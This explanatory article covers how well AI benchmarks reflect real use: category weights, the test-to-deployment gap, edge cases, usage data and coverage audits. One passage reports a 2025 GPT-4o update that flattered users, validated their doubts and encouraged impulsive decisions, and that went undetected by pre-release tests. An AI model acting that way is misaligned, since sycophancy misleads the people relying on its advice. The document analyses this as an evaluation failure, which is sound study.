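# How well AI test sets cover real use, and how question categories shape their scores

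## What a benchmark score estimates

A benchmark, or test set, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks used to score an AI model. In the simplest design, every question has a known answer, a program checks the model's response against it, and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Other designs use open-ended tasks, and a second model grades the responses against written criteria. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose between products.

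A model in use receives requests that no test contains. People phrase them differently and send them in different proportions, and a few are strange or dangerous. For a buyer, the score is mainly an estimate of how well the model will answer customers' future questions, based on how it answered test questions. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses the term "external validity" for whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones.

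*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two ways to read the same percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because the test could have contained other questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

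Even when a benchmark score generalizes beyond the test items, it estimates accuracy only on similar questions, and users may ask different ones. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced or described benchmarks. The review treats test items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. In 12.3 percent of cases, designers took all their items from readily available datasets, and in another 27.0 percent they took some of them from such datasets. This method does not ensure that each kind of question is as common in the test as it is in real use.

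### Categories and weights

The deployment distribution is the relative frequency of each request a system receives in real use. Nobody can list the frequency of every possible request, so evaluators sort requests into categories (called strata in statistics), each covering one subject, skill or hazard. A category's weight is the fraction of the overall score that depends on its result. Every overall score has weights, whether or not anybody chose them. If each question counts the same, a category with 500 of a test's 1,000 questions has a weight of one half.

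These unchosen weights vary a good deal between tests with similar aims. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the contents of 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other attributes, mostly with an automatic classifier. It compared three collections that people use to summarize general ability. Humanities and social science made up 25.5 percent of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put their own questions to models. They made up more than half of both MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam, and MixEval, which was designed to match real user queries.

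### One test, two models, three averages

Suppose a company wants an assistant for the general public and has a test with 1,000 questions in four categories. It also knows roughly what its users ask for.

| Category | Test questions | Share of test | Share of traffic | Model A accuracy | Model B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 50% | 15% | 90% | 80% |
| Mathematics | 300 | 30% | 10% | 80% | 75% |
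| Writing | 150 | 15% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Medical advice | 50 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 90% |

The pooled average, or micro-average, is the score over all the questions, so each category's weight is proportional to its number of questions. The equal-category average, or macro-average, is the mean of the four category scores, so each category has a weight of a quarter. A traffic-weighted average weights each category by its share of real requests. Each average is calculated by multiplying every category's accuracy by its weight and adding the results. The sums below list the categories in the order coding, mathematics, writing, medical advice.

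| Average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 45 + 24 + 10.5 + 3 = **82.5** | 40 + 22.5 + 12.75 + 4.5 = **79.75** |
| Equal-category | 22.5 + 20 + 17.5 + 15 = **75** | 20 + 18.75 + 21.25 + 22.5 = **82.5** |
| Traffic-weighted | 13.5 + 8 + 38.5 + 12 = **72** | 12 + 7.5 + 46.75 + 18 = **84.25** |

Model A wins by 2.75 points on the pooled average and loses by 12.25 on the traffic-weighted one, although both averages use the same answers. A is 10 points better at coding and 5 points better at mathematics, while B is 15 points better at writing and 30 points better at medical advice. The subjects where A leads make up 80 percent of the test's weight but only 25 percent of users' requests.

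The equal-category average ranks B first here, as does weighting by traffic, but the two agree only by coincidence. A software firm whose users send 80 percent coding requests, with the rest split evenly among the other three categories, would do better with A, yet the equal-category average would still rank B first. This average is useful for exposing a weak small category. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a system classifies 80 of 100 cases correctly, for a pooled score of 80.0 percent. It finds only half the members of one class, and the equal-weight average of the class results is 74.4 percent.

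Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, and two of those categories hold 52 of the tasks. It averages scores by category to keep the large categories from dominating. *GENEB* ranked 40 models both with and without this adjustment, and the two orders were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would mean identical orders). Presumably the models that did well in the large categories mostly did well in the small ones too. When two models have opposite strengths, as Models A and B do, the weights determine which one ranks higher.

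General-purpose language models seem to lie somewhere in between. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also reports an experiment with 15 models whose weights are public. The researchers repeatedly drew English test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, in MixEval's proportions and in Chatbot Arena's. Accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points per model across the four methods. The ranking stayed broadly the same, but individual models changed places. On questions chosen to suit a legal chatbot, a different model ranked first than on a generic set.

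A capability profile lists a model's results by category, which avoids having to choose weights. Model A's profile is 90, 80, 70, 60, a spread that its overall score of 82.5 hides. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measures how much overall scores hide for real models. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall difference was 1.24 points, while the typical difference within a subject had a median of 4.70 points. The within-subject figure is larger partly because a lead in one subject and a deficit in another cancel in the overall score, but not when the sizes of the differences are averaged.

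*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), a position paper that draws on 28 cases of deployed systems, uses the term "distributional concealment" for a high average score that coexists with severe failure for some group of people or in some setting. Traffic weights do not solve this problem because they leave out severity, meaning how much harm one failure does, and still count a wrong drug dose the same as a clumsy sentence.

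### The gap between test and use

The example follows a general identity. Write *t* for a category's share of the test, *d* for its share of deployment and *a* for the model's accuracy in it. Summing over all the categories:

Test score = Σ *t* × *a*

Deployment score = Σ *d* × *a*

Gap = test score − deployment score = Σ (*t* − *d*) × *a*

For Model A, the gap is 0.35 × 90 + 0.20 × 80 − 0.40 × 70 − 0.15 × 60 = 10.5 points. For Model B, the same calculation gives −4.5 points. The pooled score therefore overstates A and understates B, and together these errors shift the difference between the two models' scores by 15 points.

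Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences *t* − *d* add up to zero. A model with the same accuracy in every category therefore has no gap, however badly the test's proportions match the traffic. A gap arises only when the shares differ and the model's accuracy is uneven, and these two factors also limit its size. In the example, 55 percent of the test's weight would have to move to another category for the test to match the traffic. A model's gap cannot exceed that fraction times the difference in accuracy between its best and worst categories, which comes to 16.5 points for A and 8.25 for B. So an evaluator who knows only roughly what users ask can still work out how wrong the pooled score might be.

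Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, reach a similar result by placing questions on a scale from easy to hard instead of sorting them by subject. Each question counts equally, so the benchmark weights each level of difficulty by the share of its questions at that level. They compare this weighting with a target distribution, the mix of difficulty that the evaluator cares about, and prove a limit on how far the benchmark can misstate the difference between two models. The limit is how steeply that difference can change along the scale, multiplied by how far the benchmark's questions would have to shift, on average, to match the target. If one model's true lead is larger than this limit, the benchmark cannot reverse their order. The argument concerns only difficulty, but a mismatch in subjects likewise matters when the difference between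 the models varies from subject to subject.

The identity rests on an assumption. It uses one accuracy per category for both the test and deployment, so the test questions in a category have to resemble the requests they stand for. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) builds the same condition into its definition of a deployment-weighted score: the shares of different kinds of request may change, while the results within each kind stay as they were. Anyone who knows the traffic shares can reweight a test score with them. Where the condition fails, the new score is still wrong. (Each accuracy also carries sampling error, the chance variation that comes from asking only so many questions.)

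The condition failed badly in a case involving medical advice. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reexamined a randomized trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong with a patient. On the original benchmark, where physicians wrote the cases and each prompt held all the information, the models gave the correct diagnosis 95 percent of the time. Accuracy was 83 percent with queries that patients wrote themselves, 64 percent when the information came out over several turns of conversation, and 34 percent when real users made the final decision. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 points of the fall to the form of the conversations, which a better benchmark could reproduce, and the other 30 to what people do with the model's answers, which no set of questions can capture.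 They caution that the numbers from this one case may not hold elsewhere.

The subject stayed the same, so no one could have predicted the fall by changing the category shares. If Model B's score on medical advice dropped from 90 percent to 34 percent with real users, its traffic-weighted score would drop from 84.25 to 73.05, even if every share in the table were correct.

Evaluators can measure, at least crudely, how far test prompts are from real ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 queries from logs of ordinary chats. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity score of 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The paper concludes that a clean result on such a benchmark "says nothing about deployment without a linking assumption". Some of that distance is expected, since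 most people who use a chatbot are not trying to extract anything harmful, and the paper notes that ordinary chats are only one part of what a deployed system meets. The distance alone therefore doesn't show how much comes from a wrong mix of categories, which the identity accounts for, and how much comes from unrealistic questions within a category, which it doesn't.

### Edge cases

An edge case is a situation that is rare or unforeseen in use and in which the system may fail. The term covers three problems, and a test set can miss each for a different reason.

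One is the rare input, a request that hardly anybody sends and that the model handles badly. In the identity, it is a category with a tiny deployment share. If such requests make up a thousandth of the traffic and the model fails on all of them, the deployment score falls by a tenth of a percentage point, and a test of ordinary size may well include none of them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied such failures, including responses that run far too long. Ordinary prompts seldom trigger these responses, so average-case tests do not reveal them. Because the researchers fixed the models' settings so that a given prompt always produced the same response, failures were rare only because the prompts that caused them were rare.

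Another kind of rare failure is a bad output on an ordinary input. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer thousands of times and then a bad one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats inputs and outputs as two separate axes of safety testing. For some queries in its experiments, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. Those queries were requests for harmful help, so the figures do not carry over to everyday questions, but random word choice can cause rare failures there too. A test that makes one trial (a single attempt at a question) will almost always record a pass. A wider variety of questions would help to find rare inputs, but to measure how often one question goes wrong, an evaluator has to ask it many times.

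Situations nobody foresaw are the hardest to test for, because they have no category and so no term in the sum. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results on the company's standard tests had generally looked good, but that none of the tests it ran before release tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. But the company had not recognized how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier.

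A purer example comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and this had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then temporarily suspended service in the area. The designers had foreseen each intersection as a separate case, but a test made up of single intersections, however many, would not have included the backlog.

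## Describing the deployment and checking what a test covers

The gap between a model's test score and its deployment score depends on the share of test questions and the share of real requests that fall into each category. Anyone who has the test can count its questions by category, but the deployment shares are harder to get. An evaluator has to define the deployment, choose a unit to count, find usage data, and sort the test questions and real requests into the same categories. Some of these choices can change which model scores higher.

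### Who uses the system, for what, and within what limits

A deployment description is a short statement of who will use a system, what they will use it for and what the system may do. The company that wants an assistant for the general public might write that its users are adults in Britain, mostly on phones, who want help with writing, code, mathematics and their health. In this example, the assistant can search the web but cannot open users' files. It gives general medical information, does not prescribe, and directs anyone in an emergency to a phone line.

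The details of a deployment determine which test questions are relevant. People on phones tend to write short messages with typing errors, so test prompts that are long and polished are a poor match. If the assistant cannot open files, its skill with spreadsheets doesn't matter until it can.

Some users will ask the assistant for a prescription even though it isn't allowed to give one, and its reply is part of how well the product works. The description of the deployment therefore needs a category for requests outside the intended use, with a note on what a good reply would be.

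A topic label alone doesn't fully describe a task. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, suggest recording four things about any benchmark of professional work: the activity it represents, the conditions under which the system works, the product that the work must leave for the next person, and the part of that product that the score checks. An evaluator can record the same four things for the deployment and compare the two. One of the paper's examples is drafting a grant review. The label "grant review" covers both drafting from a prepared file and searching a whole archive first, but the work is different because somebody has already selected the evidence in the file.

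For the activity entry, Hua and colleagues grouped job tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, into 18 activities such as analysis, record-keeping and advising. They tried the form on three benchmark tasks, which gave 12 entries. When a second author filled it in independently, 7 entries matched fully and 5 partly. After they clarified the definitions, 10 of a third author's entries matched fully. People can apparently use the form consistently, but only after agreeing on what its terms mean.

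### Choosing the unit to count

The company calculates its traffic shares by counting requests. Counting users, hours of work or money instead would change the shares. Suppose a skilled person without AI would need 40 minutes for a typical coding request, 10 minutes for a mathematics request, and 4 minutes for a writing or medical one.

| Category | Share of requests | Minutes of work per request | Share of working time |
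|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 15% | 40 | 60% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Writing | 55% | 4 | 22% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 4 | 8% |

Model B leads by 12.25 points when the unit is requests, but Model A is slightly ahead, 82.2 to 81.4, when the unit is working time. The models' answers and the customers are the same in both cases.

A company that wants to know how often somebody gets a bad answer would naturally count requests. An employer who wants to know how much labor a model could save would count hours, or multiply them by wages to get a value in money. Counting users gives every customer the same weight, so a few heavy users don't dominate. None of these units accounts for how serious a bad answer is, and counting hours cuts medical advice from 20 to 8 percent of the total.

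Real usage data shows similar swings. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes how people use its Claude models. Among work-related conversations, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app therefore uses roughly as many tokens as 15 explanations. The report also links usage to a survey of regular users. Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions.

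Counting messages causes a different problem. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of conversation. In Claude Code, where the model works more independently, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Counting messages would therefore give the chat version 13 times the weight.

Agents, which carry out a job in many steps, make the choice of unit harder still. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels those calls as distinct tasks, according to the company's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Coding's share of calls can therefore grow even if the number of coding jobs doesn't. The whole job is usually the better unit for an agent, because tests of agents also score the whole job as a pass or a fail. The test shares and the deployment shares have to use the same unit.

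### Where usage data comes from

If a product already exists, the company's own production logs are the closest match to its future traffic, but the mix of uses in them depends on when the company samples them. According to Anthropic, personal use rises from around 35 percent of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a single week. Coursework fell from 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in the November 2025 sample to 12 percent in the February 2026 sample, which Anthropic partly attributes to students being on winter break. A sample spread over a year would avoid most of these timing effects.

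A company without its own chat logs has to use someone else's. Two public collections are WildChat, which contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations from the team that started Chatbot Arena. Researchers can read and relabel every conversation in both. Their weakness is that people who find a free research site are more likely than most to work with software or be curious about AI, and people who know strangers will read their chats may leave out private matters.

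It is possible to check some of this bias. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) took the Australian part of WildChat, labeled it with a scheme from an earlier large study of ChatGPT, and compared the two only on dimensions that both had defined in the same way. (How well WildChat predicts a product's failures in production is a separate question.)

Developers have far more data and publish summaries of it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025. Three topics made up nearly 80 percent of the conversations. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance accounted for about 29 percent, writing had fallen from 36 to 24 percent, and seeking information had grown from 14 to 24 percent.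 National Review reports from the same study that only 4.2 percent of messages concerned computer programming.

Anthropic found a very different share on Claude.ai, where tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of conversations in February 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because ChatGPT's counts messages about programming, Claude's counts conversations whose task belongs to a group of jobs, and they are more than half a year apart. But such a wide gap probably also reflects different users. A new company that based its test on ChatGPT's shares would get a very different test from one that used Claude's, so it has to judge which product's users its own will resemble. It also has to accept the developer's categories, because developers publish the shares but not the conversations behind them.

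Occupational statistics don't depend on who has signed up for which product. O\*NET lists the tasks that make up each US occupation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes how many people hold each job and what they earn. Together they describe work that nobody yet brings to an AI system, which usage logs can't do. But they cover only paid work in one country and leave out personal use, which Chatterji and colleagues found had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of ChatGPT use. They also don't measure how often people in each job would want help with it.

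### Labeling tests and traffic with one taxonomy

The last step is to sort the test items and the requests into the same taxonomy, a fixed list of defined categories, and calculate the difference between each category's share of the test and its share of the requests. If the test items and requests are sorted using different lists, the shares may differ only because the labels do.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations of the US labor market. In an agent benchmark, a model works step by step in an environment such as a web browser.

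They built two taxonomies from O\*NET. One covers domains of work, starting with 23 job families, such as management or law, and branching into occupations and then specific tasks. The other covers skills, by which they mean activities that occur in many jobs. It groups 41 of them, including getting information and working with computers, under four broad headings.

Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to label the benchmark tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the instructions and the whole taxonomy and listed every branch the task touched, so one task could count toward several domains. Labeling every task would have cost too much, so for the larger benchmarks they drew tasks in batches of five until further batches added little new. This left 10,288 tasks in all. GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2 percent of them and a valid skill for 95.5 percent.

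People then checked a sample of the labels. The main text describes two annotators and 90 tasks, with agreement of 90.9 percent on domains and 89.3 percent on skills. The appendix describes three graduate students who checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92 and 93 percent of the time. By either account, roughly one label in ten is open to dispute. Many of the disputed tasks were vague, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing.

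Together the benchmarks covered 56.5 percent of the domain taxonomy and 85.4 percent of the skill taxonomy, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. Skill coverage is higher because an activity such as getting information occurs in nearly every job, so even a narrow set of tasks involves many skills.

The coverage figures greatly understate how unevenly benchmark tasks are spread across job families. The tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment by Wang and colleagues' count (Anthropic's figure is 4 percent, which would make the mismatch worse). Management accounts for 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7 percent, and law for 0.3 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, along with 71 percent of architecture and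 engineering and 70 percent of law, so physical work cannot explain these small shares. They suggest that designers choose tasks that are easy to write down and check automatically.

The same pattern holds for skills. Benchmark tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weighted each job by how much it relies on a skill, these two skills accounted for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment. Hardly any benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

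How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people in every industry use software, so better programming may speed up other work too. If computing made up 35 percent of a test, that would be several times its share of US jobs and far more than its share of consumer requests to ChatGPT, but it would match Claude.ai use in February 2026. A government that wants to know which jobs AI could affect needs to compare the test with employment, while a company choosing a model for its own customers needs to compare it with their requests.

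### Choosing tasks by economic value

A designer who cares about the whole economy can start from economic statistics and write the tasks afterward. OpenAI built its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) this way. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes up to five occupations, those with the highest total wages among the ones whose work is mostly digital. GPT-4o classified every O\*NET task as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

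The test set covers 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and reviewers checked each task at least three times. Each task's dollar value is the time it takes multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation, so a four-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $50 an hour is worth $200.

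The method gives GDPval broad coverage. In Wang and colleagues' audit, no other benchmark covered more job families or more skills, even though they used only the 220 tasks that OpenAI had published. But GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation in the full set and 5 in the public one, so each of the 44 occupations has equal weight in a pooled average, whether its workers earn $10 billion a year in total or $200 billion. Economic value therefore affects which occupations are in the test but not how much each one counts. Anyone who wants a score weighted by value can calculate one from the dollar figures.

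GDPval also leaves out much of what people in these occupations do. It has no tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. Each task comes with its full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval also covers only some occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 further tasks that adds 36 occupations, for a combined total of 80. The GDPWorks tasks are longer, with a median of 4 hours of expert time against 2.34 for GDPval, and its creators state that the set is not weighted by GDP.

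### When the public writes the questions

Another approach is to let users supply the questions, as Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) does, though this may not guarantee a realistic mix of questions. Users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 of the votes, cast between April and July 2025 on 53 models.

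The researchers used a language model to write a short description of each prompt's topic, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters, and sorted the clusters into 53 categories under 8 headings, with corrections by hand. Software and AI topics made up about 30 percent of the prompts. That is twice the share of coding in the example company's assistant and about seven times the share of programming in ChatGPT messages, though the categories differ. The site attracts developers, so its users, though real, are not typical.

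The mix of question categories affects how models rank. Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each category and compared these rankings with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. Some of the differences in rank are due to chance because small categories have fewer votes, and Jung and colleagues adjusted for this. Chance is not a plausible explanation for minimax-m1's result in mathematics, where it won 138 of its 168 decided comparisons.

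The data also contains prompts that no assistant's designer would plan for. More than 1,000 are greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79 percent of those cases. A question about how many r's are in "strawberry" appears 205 times. Jung and colleagues warn that such prompts can distort the rankings. But these prompts make up only about 1 percent of the votes, so the subject mix is the larger concern.

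### Gaps inside a category

A test can have the right share of questions on each subject and still repeat the same few situations within a subject. Finding these gaps requires more specific labels than "coding" or "customer service", and the kind of label needed depends on the task.

In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used commands to check what a test covers for agents that work in a computer's command line. They started from 80,870 recordings of terminal sessions that developers had posted on a public site, and used language models to work out each developer's goal, rebuild the software environment and write automatic checks. This gave 1,530 tasks, which they compared with the 241 distinct tasks in Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark that experts write by hand. The new tasks use 1,280 different commands, 91 percent of which do not occur in Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench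 also severely underrepresents several everyday kinds of work, including managing cloud infrastructure and running groups of software containers.

The 91 percent figure overstates the gap, partly because a set six times as large will contain more commands whatever its source. A missing command also does not necessarily mean a missing ability. When models solved one of the new tasks, their commands had a median overlap of only 21.4 percent with the human solution. Specialist tools do matter in some cases, since in 55.3 percent of failed attempts the model never tried a specialist tool that the human solution used. The missing kinds of work are better evidence of a gap than the number of commands.

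Chu and colleagues also compared scores on the two tests and found a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.5, for example, scored nearly 83 percent on Terminal-Bench and 53.5 percent on a hand-checked set of 200 of the new tasks. But they compared only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. That range is too wide to show whether the two tests measure different abilities.

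The recordings are also biased because developers chose which sessions to post, and most are planned demonstrations rather than ordinary debugging. Chu and colleagues removed sessions that used full-screen text editors, so that only work done purely by typing commands remained. They also removed sessions that depended on Windows or proprietary software because they could not replay them reliably.

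*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) studies tau-bench, a family of customer-service tests. The model being tested plays an agent for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and a second model plays the customer. The agent helps the customer by using tools that, for example, look up a booking or issue a refund. Keren and colleagues define coverage by the order in which a task requires these tools. Two customers with different names and stories who both need a lookup followed by a refund therefore count as the same case.

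People usually write such a test by inventing a story and working out the tool sequence from it. Keren and colleagues started with the sequences instead. They generated thousands of possible sequences, used a language model to discard the implausible ones, grouped the rest by similarity and wrote a task around one representative of each group. The typical difference between two sequences, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, rose by up to 124 percent compared with the original test. The proportion of distinct short runs of tools rose by up to 111 percent. Size cannot explain the greater variety, because both versions have the same number of tasks in each of the three businesses.

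Scores fell sharply. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 82 to 56 percent on the airline tasks and from 94 to 61 percent on the telecom tasks. But besides broadening the test's coverage, Keren and colleagues made the tasks harder by having customers give vague or mistaken information and by adding misleading records to the database. In a separate comparison on airline and retail tasks, the added difficulty alone lowered success rates by 36 to 55 percent. The drop therefore doesn't show how much the original test's narrow coverage had inflated scores.

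A varied test may also be unrepresentative. A language model judged the new sequences plausible, but none came from an airline's records. If most callers want to change a flight, a test that spreads its tasks evenly over every combination of tools gives unusual calls too much weight. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but its average score is a poor estimate of how often customers will get what they need.

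### Estimating the share of requests nobody has seen

Even a large sample of traffic will miss some types of request. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the approximate share of traffic that belongs to the missing types. It is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of requests in the sample. If 80 of 1,000 sampled requests belong to types seen exactly once, about 8 percent of future traffic will be of types not yet seen.

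If we remove one of the 1,000 requests at random and treat it as the next to arrive, its type is new compared with the other 999 only if that type appeared only once in the full sample. The chance of picking such a request is 80 in 1,000.

The algebra leads to the same place. Write *p* for a type's true share of the traffic and *n* for the number of requests in the sample, and assume that each request is an independent draw. The chance that the type appears exactly once is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing by *n* leaves:

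Expected share seen once = Σ *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

Here (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> is the chance that *n* − 1 requests include none of that type. The sum is therefore the share of traffic that a sample of *n* − 1 requests would miss on average. With 1,000 requests, the difference between *n* and *n* − 1 is negligible. The estimate varies from sample to sample, and another 1,000 requests from the same traffic could easily contain 70 or 90 types seen once.

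An evaluator who already has a test can measure its coverage more directly by drawing fresh requests and counting how many belong to a type the test lacks. If 120 of 1,000 do, the test misses about 12 percent of the traffic. This count is useless if the evaluator wrote the test from those same 1,000 requests, because the test then has a question for every type in the sample. The count would be zero, while the Good-Turing estimate would still be 8 percent.

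The estimate doesn't identify the missing requests. The 8 percent could consist of a hundred types or a hundred thousand, and they could be harmless or dangerous. The estimate is also too low if requests arrive in clumps. If one person sends the same odd request 50 times, its type no longer counts as seen once, and the sample looks more complete than it is. Taking one request per user reduces this problem but changes the unit being sampled from requests to users.

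The estimate of how much use remains unseen depends most of all on the labels. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations. By February, almost every task in its new sample had appeared in an earlier one. This overlap may make the unseen share look smaller than it was, because the labels came from O\*NET's fixed list of tasks, and a classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will give a new kind of request the nearest existing label. With only the four categories of the company's test, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero almost from the first day.

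### How an audit can mislead

Coarse labels also hide differences between a test and real traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the earlier study, examined conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It points out that OpenAI's category "Seeking Information" includes interpreting symptoms, celebrity trivia and legal questions. A test could match this category's share of traffic exactly but fill it with trivia and include no questions about symptoms. The study therefore also grouped conversations by their content, without a fixed list of categories.

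Forcing each conversation into one category also loses information. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), which analyzes Microsoft's usage data, a language model first wrote a profile of each user from all of that person's conversations. It then assigned each conversation the one domain with the strongest evidence. A conversation that starts with a medical question and ends with a letter to an insurer would be counted under only one domain. The profile helps with ambiguous messages, but it could also lead the model to misclassify an unusual request as one of the person's usual topics, and unusual requests are often the ones an audit is meant to find.

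Labeling errors distort small categories most. Suppose 1 percent of requests concern law, and a classifier recognizes 90 percent of these but wrongly labels 2 percent of all other requests as law. The measured share will be 0.9 + 1.98 = 2.88 percent, nearly three times the true figure, and more than two thirds of the requests labeled as law will be about something else. Using the same classifier on the test and the traffic cancels only part of the error, because tidy test questions are easier to classify than real messages. It is better to label a random sample of each by hand and use these samples to correct the shares. About one label in ten was open to dispute in Wang and colleagues' audit, so its 0.3 percent share for law could be wrong by a large factor, though the concentration on computing is much less likely to be an error.

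Coverage figures can also make a thin test look thorough. Wang and colleagues count a branch of the taxonomy as covered if it has at least one task. Management, with 1.4 percent of the examples, and law, with 0.3 percent, both count as covered. If a category has only one question, a model's accuracy in it can only be 0 or 100 percent. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, which is not much better for judging any one job, and Hua and colleagues note that showing coverage of an occupation would take more sampling. An audit should therefore give the number of questions in each category next to the coverage figure.

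Even a category with plenty of questions may not test what its label describes. Hua and colleagues read the automatic checks for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of the tasks, a program could alter the data it was supposed to preserve and still pass. One task requires the model to upload a particular file of user records. They wrote three faulty programs for it: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed the task's six checks but failed an added check that compared the uploaded records with the original file. A coverage audit would have counted this task as a test of record-keeping, although its six checks only tested whether some records arrived.

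Finally, traffic changes as models improve. In mid-2025, most use of Claude was conversational. A year later, Anthropic reported that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model did by itself, and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used AI. Coding has been moving from the chat product to tools that call the model directly, so a test matched to the chat logs would give coding less weight each quarter even while total coding work grew. OpenAI's trouble with the sycophantic GPT-4o update also came from a change in use, as many more people were asking for personal advice than a year before.

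Logs are especially misleading about tasks that the current model does badly, because people stop asking for help with them. This may be one reason managers are common among Claude's surveyed users while management tasks are rare in its sessions. Many respondents named judgment and management as things AI cannot do. If a new model could do them, requests for them would probably rise, and last year's logs would contain few examples to test it on. A company that expects its next model to do more can take some of its test questions from occupational data, as GDPval does, and relabel its traffic soon after release to find out which of those tasks people give the model.

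## How many questions it takes to rule out a rare failure

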